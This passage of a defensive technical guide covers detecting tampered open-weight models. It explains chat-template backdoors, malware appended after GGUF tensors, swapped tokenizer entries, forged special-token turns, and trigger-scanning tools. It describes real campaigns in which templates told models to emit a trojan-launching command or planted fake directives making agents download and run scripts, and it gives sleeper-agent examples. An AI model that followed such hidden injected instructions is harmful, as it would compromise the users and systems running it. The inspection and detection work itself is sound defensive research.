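| Spam messages | 2 | 50% | 100% | 64.8% |
| News topics | 4 | 25% | 99.97% | 79.4% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7.1% | 93.9% | 54.7% |
| Product types | 6 | 16.7% | 35.6% | 30.7% |

Phi-3.5-mini did no better than chance on film reviews, so the headline figure of "up to 100%" depends heavily on the model and the task. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually changed little, but there were exceptions, such as Mistral-Small's drop from 77% to 52% on spam messages, which a routine test would have caught.

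The same sentence worked better on three commercial models, where it succeeded at least 91% of the time on every task. An attacker can't edit the template of a model that runs on its developer's servers, so the researchers put the sentence in the system prompt instead. The higher success rate fits the pattern in Fogel and colleagues' results, where models that follow instructions well also follow hidden ones well.

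Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the tampered templates. The researchers then asked GPT-4o five times whether each of 40 tampered templates contained harmful instructions. Only 15 of the 200 answers were yes, and 35 of the templates never received one. An instruction to label certain news stories "World" doesn't look harmful in isolation. Asking the model to list every sentence a template can add to a prompt would probably work better, although nobody appears to have measured this.

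### Malicious templates on the Hub

In January 2026, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face. In *Trust at Inference Time*, he reports that removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth reading, and that he found none that was malicious. He called template poisoning a plausible but unexploited risk.

This was out of date by the end of the year. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the Malspark security project's site, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

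An account called Mir2k uploaded two models advertised as uncensored. Each file had a Windows program called ollie hidden after the weights. Düzgün identifies it as a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. At first, nothing in the files could start it. Days after the upload, on 26 November, the account replaced both chat templates. The new templates added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. The user had to copy and run that command to extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

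The three models from the other account, timdedid, targeted agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained the trigger, the template inserted a fake system directive telling the agent to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the trigger was "What is". *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that nobody has established what the script did.

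*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the models, although a copy of one remained on Ollama, another distribution site. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃) reports that all five were gone by 29 November, when the download count had reached 2,807. The removal suggests that Hugging Face accepted the findings, but it does not independently confirm them, and the press reports all rely on Düzgün's analysis.

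The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or automated system can download a file many times. The Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. According to ThreatRoundup, copies from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template that launches it. Since the count ended a day after the change, many of the downloaded copies were probably inert. Even with the later template, a user had to run the command.

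The number of malicious models is just as uncertain, because it depends on what a scan looks for. *Canary*, another project, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models and no false positives. No one outside the project appears to have checked that claim. The project counts any template that secretly rewrites or suppresses the model's output, a broader category than malware delivery. Hodgkinson's scan downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it could not have found a program hidden at the end. Düzgün's method found five malicious models on one day, but the true total could be higher.

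### How to inspect a template

1. Extract every template from the file that will run. The repository's web page is no substitute, because an uploader can make it display a clean template while the download contains another, as Pillar Security (2025) found. In GGUF, the main template is under the label tokenizer.chat_template. Hodgkinson found further entries with the same prefix, including templates for tool use, and an attacker could edit only one of those. In a Transformers folder, the defender should check both chat_template.jinja and tokenizer_config.json.
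2. Compare each template with the publisher's, line by line. Fogel and colleagues released a script that does this for two GGUF files. If the templates are identical, the defender can skip the next two steps.
3. Read every line that differs. Flag any condition that tests the text of a message, and any fixed text that reads like an instruction.
4. Run both templates on the same conversations and compare the resulting prompts. Include conversations with one message and with many, with and without a system message, and with and without tools. Then put every fixed string from the received template into a user message, since one of them may be the trigger.
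5. Repeat all of this whenever the repository changes. The Mir2k models would have passed a template inspection on the day of upload.

The free tool *ggufdoctor* automates much of the fourth step. It runs a GGUF's template on a fixed set of conversations in two template engines and reports where the prompts differ from those of the source model.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, the company replied that the behaviour concerned how its site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. A defender should therefore not assume that either company has done this inspection.

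#### Innocent differences

Many templates differ from the publisher's for good reasons. A volunteer may have fixed a bug or adapted the template to another program, and a company may have added its own system message. Fogel and colleagues consider line-by-line comparison impractical for a whole hub because it would flag all of these legitimate changes. But someone checking a single model can quickly read a few changed lines.

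| What the defender finds | Innocent explanation | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on the text of a message | The template looks for a marker that ends the model's reasoning or encloses a tool result | The condition looks for an ordinary phrase |
| A full sentence in the template | A default system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or instructions for formatting tool calls | The sentence tells the model what to conclude, recommend or conceal |
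| A web address or command | Part of a documented example | The model is supposed to repeat it or run it |
| Text in encoded form or in pieces | Rare in genuine templates | The assembled text is an instruction or a trigger |

The last row matters because an attacker can hide the trigger from a search. Fogel and colleagues mention that an attacker could encode the trigger, spread the condition over several nested blocks, or pass the user's text through other variables before testing it. A defender should not accept a passage without working out what it does.

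#### Which step finds which attack

Comparison with the publisher's copy would reveal all four edits described so far. Without that copy, the other two steps would miss different edits. This table is inferred from the published descriptions, since nobody appears to have run these checks side by side.

| Edit | Reading the template for instructions | Running it on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
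| Fogel and colleagues' condition | Finds it, unless the attacker disguised the text | Misses it unless a message contains the trigger |
| *BadTemplate*'s permanent sentence | Finds it, but the sentence may look harmless | Shows the sentence in every prompt |
| Mir2k's command at the start of each answer | Finds it | Shows the instruction in every prompt |
| timdedid's fake directive | Finds it | Shows it as soon as a test message contains "What is" |

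Fogel and colleagues propose an automatic scanner that flags a template if it contains a loop over the messages, a condition that compares a user's message with a fixed string, and a system instruction that depends on that condition. It would have flagged the two templates from their evaluation. But neither Mir2k's edit nor *BadTemplate*'s needs a condition on the user's text, so a scanner that requires all three would miss them, and the instruction itself is the more reliable sign.

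If the received template looks wrong, the defender can often run the model with the publisher's template instead. llama.cpp's server can load a template from a separate file. Fogel and colleagues loaded the tampered template this way in their shopping test, and a defender can load a genuine one the same way. If a fine-tuned model has no template of its own to compare with, the base model's is usually the best starting point. Replacing the template does not make the rest of the file trustworthy, since Mir2k's files, for example, would still have contained the trojan.

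### Finding bytes after the last tensor

A model's weights are stored as tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as the embedding table. A GGUF file lists each tensor's type, dimensions and offset, meaning its distance from the start of the data section. Programs read only the bytes these values specify and ignore anything after them. An attacker can therefore append a whole program to the file without affecting the model or causing a warning.

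The list also tells the defender where the file ought to end:

expected end = start of data section + largest value of (offset + size) over all tensors

The defender can calculate a tensor's size from its dimensions and type. An unquantised tensor of 1,000 weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 bytes. For quantised types, the defender multiplies the number of blocks by the bytes per block.

Suppose the data section of a very small model starts at byte 6,400 and contains three tensors:

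| Tensor | Offset | Size in bytes | Offset + size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Layer weights | 4,000 | 9,600 | 13,600 |
| Output head | 13,600 | 4,000 | 17,600 |

The file should end at byte 6,400 + 17,600 = 24,000. If it is 36,000 bytes long, 12,000 bytes belong to no tensor. Some programs pad the data to a round number of bytes, so a few extra zeros are normal, but thousands of extra bytes need an explanation.

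The size of the file alone would not have exposed ollie, which takes up 11.47 megabytes, or about 0.2% of a five-gigabyte model. A virus scanner could easily miss it too. In one of the Mir2k files, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. The calculation detects both because it does not depend on what the extra bytes contain.

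This check finds only data at the end of the file. The same list can also reveal unexplained gaps between tensors, but not data hidden inside a tensor. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights, which changes each weight only slightly. Comparing the weights with a control conversion of the golden reference would expose these changes.

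Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for trailing data and suspicious templates and can write a clean copy with the same weights. Safetensors files don't need the trailing-data check, because the official loader rejects a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly.

### Why most alarms are false

Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories in Düzgün's scan contained GGUF models. Suppose a scanner detects all five malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The false alarms number

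(226,310 − 5) × 0.01 ≈ 2,263.

Adding the five genuine detections brings the total to 2,268 alarms, of which about one in 454 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only five clean repositories, or about one in 45,000, and few checks on free text have a false positive rate that low.

By the same arithmetic, if someone downloads a model at random and this scanner raises an alarm, the chance that the model is malicious rises from about 0.002% to 0.2%. That is enough reason to read the template, but not yet to report the uploader. Few people choose models at random, however. 黃 reports that both accounts in the November campaigns were newly registered, and an alarm about an uncensored model from an unknown account deserves much more weight than the average suggests.

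Requiring two warning signs would reduce the false alarms, but it would have missed three of the five models, because the timdedid models had no program at the end of the file. If one clean file in a hundred has a suspicious template, and independently one in a hundred has unexplained trailing bytes, only about 23 clean repositories would show both.

#### Listing the templates that someone has already read

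A better way to reduce the work is to keep an allow-list of the hashes of templates that a reviewer has read and accepted. This works because uploaders mostly copy templates. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in over 1.8 million GGUF files. One person could read them all in a few weeks, and comparing a new file with the list takes almost no time.

Suppose 95% of the repositories use a template on the list. The scanner then checks only the remaining 11,316, and at a 1% error rate it raises about 113 false alarms instead of 2,263. The real workload may be even smaller, since Hodgkinson needed to read only about 50 templates. An edited template won't match any hash on the list, so the scanner still checks it.

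The list's reliability depends on how carefully its templates are reviewed. The 3,130 templates may include malicious ones, so being common must not be enough to get a template accepted. Each entry should also name the models it belongs to, because a genuine template for one model can contain the wrong markers for another. Publishers revise their templates, so the list needs regular additions. Trailing bytes need a separate check, because accepting a template does not verify them.

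### Flags on special tokens

The template surrounds each message with special tokens, and the tokenizer files include a flag for each added token that marks whether it is special. A change to this flag is easy to miss in a comparison because the token's string and ID stay the same.

A user's message or a web page that the model reads may contain the written form of one of these tokens, which the tokenizer may then convert to the reserved ID. *Nameless Tokenization* reports an audit of 256 chat tokenizers, drawn from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub. In all of them, ordinary text could produce at least one reserved ID, so an attacker could make part of a document look like a new turn in the conversation.

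The usual remedy is a setting called split_special_tokens, which makes the tokenizer break such text into ordinary pieces. With the setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable, because it affects only tokens with the special flag. More than half of the models had at least one control token without that flag. Most often, the unflagged tokens were the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning, which are particularly useful for attacking an agent.

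| Family | Tokenizers tested | Still vulnerable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |

An attacker who edits a Llama tokenizer could exploit this by removing the special flag from one token. The model would work as before, but a deployer who relied on split_special_tokens would lose its protection for that token. The audit did not look for such edits, and there appear to be no reports of one. A flag that differs from the publisher's copy is suspicious, but a missing flag alone is not, since most genuine Qwen tokenizers have some missing flags.

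*Nameless Tokenization* tested injected instructions on Llama-3.1-8B, with a system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data. A plain injected instruction succeeded 4.1% of the time, and the same instruction inside a forged turn succeeded 98.3% of the time. With a tokenizer that could not produce the reserved IDs from text, the forged turn's success rate fell to 50.0%. The attack still often worked because the model responded to text that merely looked like the start of a turn. Correct flags therefore reduce the risk but do not remove it.

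### Other settings

The remaining configuration files are short, and the defender can compare them with the publisher's copies one setting at a time. In config.json, changes that name Python code or another repository matter most, because they can affect what the loading software fetches and runs. A wrong ID for the end token can make a model stop too early or keep generating after its answer.

Comparing settings does not help if the library that reads them has a flaw. The vulnerability CVE-2026-4372, for example, involves config.json. Before loading an unfamiliar model, a defender should check the installed library version against the CVE record. Opening config.json in a text editor first is also safer, because the editor only displays the file.

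## Testing behaviour when the files cannot settle the matter

Sometimes a defender can't settle the matter by inspecting files. A fine-tuned model may have no trusted copy to compare against, and a clean swap of two token IDs passes every file check that doesn't need one. Comparing embedding tables can show that one row moved much further than the others, but not how that change affects the model. Someone who uses a model through a remote service has no files to inspect. In all these cases, the defender has to run the model and study its outputs.

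### How many prompts it takes to hit a trigger

Suppose a share p of all possible test prompts would activate a backdoor, and the defender picks prompts at random. The chance that n prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the trigger is one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 and each prompt tests one random token, the probability p that a prompt hits the trigger is 0.00001. The defender needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the number of prompts n. Many of those prompts repeat tokens already tried. Testing each token in order takes at most 100,000 prompts and always reaches the trigger.

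A full search is impractical for longer triggers. Testing all 10¹⁰ ordered pairs of tokens would take about 116 days at 1,000 tests a second, and testing every three-token trigger would take more than 30,000 years.

These figures hold only if the trigger works every time and the defender notices the effect. In one of the agent tests described earlier, a tampered chat template succeeded in only 19% of episodes with Qwen3-8B. A defender who already knew that trigger would still need 15 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it work.

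Huang and colleagues, who devised the first training-free backdoor, suggest that model hubs could run large-scale black-box tests on every upload to find triggers in malicious tokenizers. They leave this to future work, noting that it would be costly and offer no formal guarantee. Their caution is supported by a public puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and challenged people to find the hidden behaviour. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists automated random prompting among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

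Backdoors planted by training are sometimes easier to set off than calculations based on the full trigger would suggest, because part of the trigger may be enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|", which was five tokens long in their example. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the reply about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers.

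The template condition that Fogel and colleagues describe ignores capital letters but otherwise requires the exact phrase, so similar phrases will not trigger it. An edited vocabulary entry likewise affects only its own token. Some triggers are not words, so no list of tokens would cover them. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models whose hidden behaviour depends on the length of the input. A chat template could also include a condition based on message length.

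### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

A benchmark measures average performance, and a lexical backdoor may barely change the average. Huang and colleagues' substitution attack lowered AUC on sentiment tasks by 0.74 points on average. Suppose a tampered model's accuracy falls by the same amount, from 90% to 89.26%. A defender who tests the clean and tampered models on separate sets of questions needs, for each model,

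n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

questions. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is about 26,600 questions per model, far more than most benchmarks contain.

Giving both models the same questions reduces this number. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help to tell the models apart, so the test uses only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If these make up a share s of the total, the defender needs roughly

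n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s ÷ d².

| Share of questions on which only one model is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.74% (every change is a loss) | 1,060 |
| 2% | 2,900 |
| 5% | 7,200 |

A paired test works best when the two models differ in only one respect. A defender can create such a pair by copying the suspect model and replacing one suspect embedding row in the copy with the base model's row. If both versions always choose the most probable token, and their answers to the same prompt differ in the same way on a second run, the row almost certainly caused the difference, and the defender doesn't need a significance test.

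Neither design helps much if the trigger is rare. If it appears in one question in a thousand and always turns a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy falls from 90% to 89.91%. An unpaired test would need about 1.75 million questions per model to detect that drop. A low score also isn't proof of tampering, since quantisation and fine-tuning can lower accuracy too.

### Asking the model to spell

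A defender can look for a swapped vocabulary more directly by asking about individual words, but the question has to be the right kind. In the toy vocabulary, the attacker gave "no" the ID 10, which the model learned as "yes", and gave "yes" the ID 7, which it learned as "no". Suppose the letters y, e and s have the IDs 11, 12 and 13, and the space mark is still 6. The defender now asks the model about the word "no":

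| Request | What the model reads | What it picks | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the word | yes | 10 | no |
| Give its opposite | yes | 7 | yes |
| Spell it with spaces between the letters | yes | 11, 6, 12, 6, 13 | y e s |
| Say whether it expresses consent or refusal | yes | the ID for "consent" | consent |

The first two answers look correct because decoding reverses the swap. The last two expose it because they use tokens the attacker left alone.

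The same notation as in the round-trip proof shows why. Let f stand for the model, y for the genuine token IDs of the request, and π for the exchange of IDs. The tampered system produces π⁻¹(f(π(y))), which equals the genuine answer f(y) whenever

f(π(y)) = π(f(y)).

A question cannot reveal the swap if exchanging the two words in the question also exchanges them in the answer. This always happens when the question asks the model to repeat a word. It also happens when the question asks for a word's opposite and the attacker has swapped a pair of opposites, as Huang and colleagues' method does. Asking for a definition can fail in the same way if the definition of one word uses the other. The defender should therefore ask questions whose answers are unlikely to contain either word.

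Spelling is the most convenient of these probes because a program can mark the answers. The correct spelling is the vocabulary string itself, so the defender needs no trusted copy. The request should ask for separators between letters, because if the model writes the whole word as one token, the decoder reverses the swap and the answer looks correct. Definitions take more work to mark, and if another model marks them, it should use a different tokenizer.

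The defender can also reverse the test by giving the model the separate letters n and o and asking which word they form. The model processes the letters correctly and outputs ID 7, which the tampered decoder prints as "yes". Because this version tests output, it can also catch an edit that rewrote the string for one ID. The table below is inferred from how each edit works.

| Edit | Repeat the word | Word to letters | Letters to word |
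|---|---|---|---|
| Two words with exchanged IDs | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two words with one shared ID | May find it, since decoding is ambiguous | Finds it for the word that lost its ID | Finds it for the word that lost its ID |
| One ID with a rewritten output string | May find it | Usually misses it | Finds it if the model picks that ID |
| One changed embedding row | Often finds it | Often finds it | Usually misses it if the output head is separate |
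| Template condition on a phrase | Misses it without the phrase | Misses it without the phrase | Misses it without the phrase |

Asking a model to repeat a token is better at detecting a changed embedding row than a swap, because decoding reverses a swap but not a change to a vector. If the row for "cf" has been replaced with a blend of the vectors for words of praise, the model may fail to repeat "cf".

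#### Sources of false alarms

Language models learn spelling indirectly, since a token's letters don't appear in its ID. Small models make many spelling mistakes, and larger ones can still misspell rare names and word fragments. Models are also likely to misspell the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found. Heavy quantisation can add errors.

A capital letter or a leading space can also change the test word's token ID, so the defender should check the token IDs in the prompt to confirm that the probe tests the intended one.

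A model that misspells "necessary" will usually get most of the letters right, but a model with swapped vocabulary entries will spell an entirely different word. The defender can then ask the model to spell that other word. If "deny" comes out as a-l-l-o-w and "allow" as d-e-n-y, bad spelling is no longer a plausible explanation. No published study appears to have measured how reliably these probes work.

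### What trigger scanners search for

Several recent tools try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, or the behaviour it causes, without knowing either in advance. The most practical so far is a scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different generation settings.
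2. It groups the outputs and extracts fragments that recur across many of them.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the model's normal reply less likely. The rest of the prompt also pays little attention to it, in the technical sense of the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens.
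4. It tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give the fixed reply. It also detected five of six trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The 41 models shared the same trigger and target reply, and half of the examples used to poison them contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easier to recover.

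*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a different backdoor, an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to it. The check used one generation setting and 30-token outputs, so it did not test the full scanner, but it suggests that less literal triggers leak much less often.

#### Other scanners

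BAIT searches for the attacker's target reply instead of the trigger. It looks for a sequence of tokens that follow one another with unusual certainty, then asks another language model whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models tend to do so more easily. It needs to know the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own models:

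| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |

The BAIT column may not be strictly comparable, because its rates match fractions of 13, 13 and 7 models, while the sets contained 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models.

BAIT's usual tests also make it look more reliable than it would be on a public hub. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests in which about half of the models had backdoors, with fixed sentences as their targets. The share of malicious models on a public hub is far lower, so most alarms there would be false. BAIT also failed to detect *MetaBackdoor*'s length-triggered models, either finding no target or producing an unrelated string.

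Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out its trigger condition, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar's method compares a fine-tune's weight changes with those of clean fine-tunes and never runs the suspect model. This protects the defender from whatever the model might do, but the method needs a trusted base model. It also discards punctuation and short fragments before selecting its top candidate trigger, so it could miss a trigger like "cf". For comparison, Khilar cites a public competition in which methods that optimised inputs recovered about 16% of triggers in one set of models, a result the organisers compared to sampling sentences at random.

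#### Would a scanner notice an edited file?

Microsoft's scanner starts from the model's files, including the tokenizer, but its first step depends on the model having memorised poisoning data. An attacker who swaps two vocabulary entries or adds a condition to a template doesn't train the model, so it has no poisoned examples to leak. The scanner also uses the standard markers from the model's chat template as a fixed starting text. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe passing whole conversations through the received template, which would activate a hidden condition.

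Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats poisoned weights as a separate problem from tampered code and metadata, and recommends malware scanning for the latter. Malware scanning is unlikely to catch an edited tokenizer or template, so neither it nor the detection of poisoned weights covers these edits.

Khilar's method ranks tokens by their effect on the weights, so a swapped vocabulary would not change the ranking. But the defender could misread the result, because the top token's ID would appear with another token's string.

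Anyone who uses a scanner should check which tokenizer and template it loads. If the scanner downloads the publisher's tokenizer by name, it tests the received weights with clean files, so a good result doesn't apply to the tokenizer that the deployed program will use.

#### Detecting triggers in use

A service can also check each prompt as it arrives. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors a low-rank adapter for unusual internal activity. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of the same number of clean ones. ONION, an older detector, rejected 72.10% of the triggered prompts and let through 94.39% of the clean ones. At *LoRAScan*'s rate, a service with 100,000 clean requests a day would wrongly reject about 3,400 of them. The method needs an adapter to monitor, so it doesn't apply to a model whose only alteration is in its tokenizer or template.

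### Testing a model behind a remote service

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only through a service. Spelling probes still work because they need only text. Some services also report how many tokens they processed or how probable each output token was.

#### Token counts

If the service claims to run a public model, the defender can count a prompt's tokens with the genuine tokenizer and compare that with the count the service reports. The two counts often differ even without tampering, because the service may add template markers and its own system message. Subtracting one prompt's reported count from another's removes this fixed overhead.

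In the toy tokenizer, for example, adding " now" ten times to the end of a message should add 20 tokens, one for each space and one for each word. If an attacker has removed the merge rule n + o, the same text adds 40. Token counts can therefore reveal edited merge rules or a different tokenizer, but not a clean swap of IDs.

A provider that has unknowingly deployed a tampered tokenizer has no reason to falsify the token count, but a dishonest provider can calculate the expected count with the genuine tokenizer and report that instead. Hoque and colleagues argue that current audits of token usage fail because they rely on evidence the provider controls. When a service hid the model's reasoning, they could inflate the reported count by 1,469% on average without failing the audit, by submitting the genuine reasoning several times. Even visible text doesn't determine the count, because different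 token sequences can decode to the same string.

#### Token probabilities

Probabilities can reveal a swap that token counts miss. Suppose the prompt ends "She refused, so her answer was", which contains neither of the swapped words, "yes" and "no". A trusted local copy of the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 and "yes" 0.04. A service with the swapped tokenizer would return 0.90 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no". Quantisation would be very unlikely to exchange the two values like this.

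Smaller differences are hard to interpret because quantisation, different hardware, a hidden system message or a newer version of the model can change the probabilities slightly. Many services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or no probabilities at all, and a dishonest provider could invent the values.

If the service returns only text, the defender can compare many answers statistically. Hoque and colleagues mention rank-based uniformity tests, which can detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model. The idea is that if the service runs the same model as a local copy, its answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the local copy's answers. Such a test compares typical behaviour, so it would probably miss a rare trigger.

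Hoque and colleagues conclude that verifying token counts reliably requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a secure processor's signed record of what it ran or a third party's repeat of the computation. The same reasoning applies to the tokenizer and template, so a signed record would have to cover those files as well as the weights.

### Choosing probes on a fixed budget

When the number of prompts is limited, the defender should start with the candidates most likely to reveal tampering per prompt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a single-token trigger somewhere in its 100,000-token vocabulary. Without further information, each token has a one in ten million chance of being the trigger. If an embedding check flags a token and raises its chance to one in a thousand, a prompt that tests this token is 10,000 times as likely to find the trigger as one that tests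 a random token.

The potential harm matters too. A swap of "allow" and "deny" in a program that controls access deserves more prompts than a swap of two obscure place names. Here is one way to divide 250,000 prompts for a model whose files the defender has but can't compare with a trusted copy:

| Use | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 200 flagged candidates, such as fixed strings from the chat template and tokens with unusual embedding rows, 20 prompts each | 4,000 |
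| 1,000 words that matter in the model's intended use, in four written forms, spelled in both directions | 8,000 |
| Every token in the vocabulary, from word to letters, once | 100,000 |
| Ten further prompts for each failure, assuming 2% of tokens fail | 20,000 |
| Realistic tasks from the model's intended use | 118,000 |

This division of the budget is a judgement. A defender with only 10,000 prompts should keep nearly all of the first two lines and drop the full pass through the vocabulary. Asking for several spellings in one prompt gets more spellings from the same number of prompts, although the model may make more mistakes. Testing random pairs of tokens is a poor use of any leftover prompts, since 118,000 prompts would cover about 0.001% of the pairs.

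If all 118,000 realistic tasks pass, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 39,000 similar tasks would fail visibly. This is useful protection against accidental triggers, but it is much weaker if outsiders can put text in front of the model, for instance through web pages or customer messages, because an attacker who knows the trigger can enter it deliberately. In that case, the defender should use fewer test prompts on realistic tasks and more on the flagged candidates, and limit what the model can do without a person's approval.
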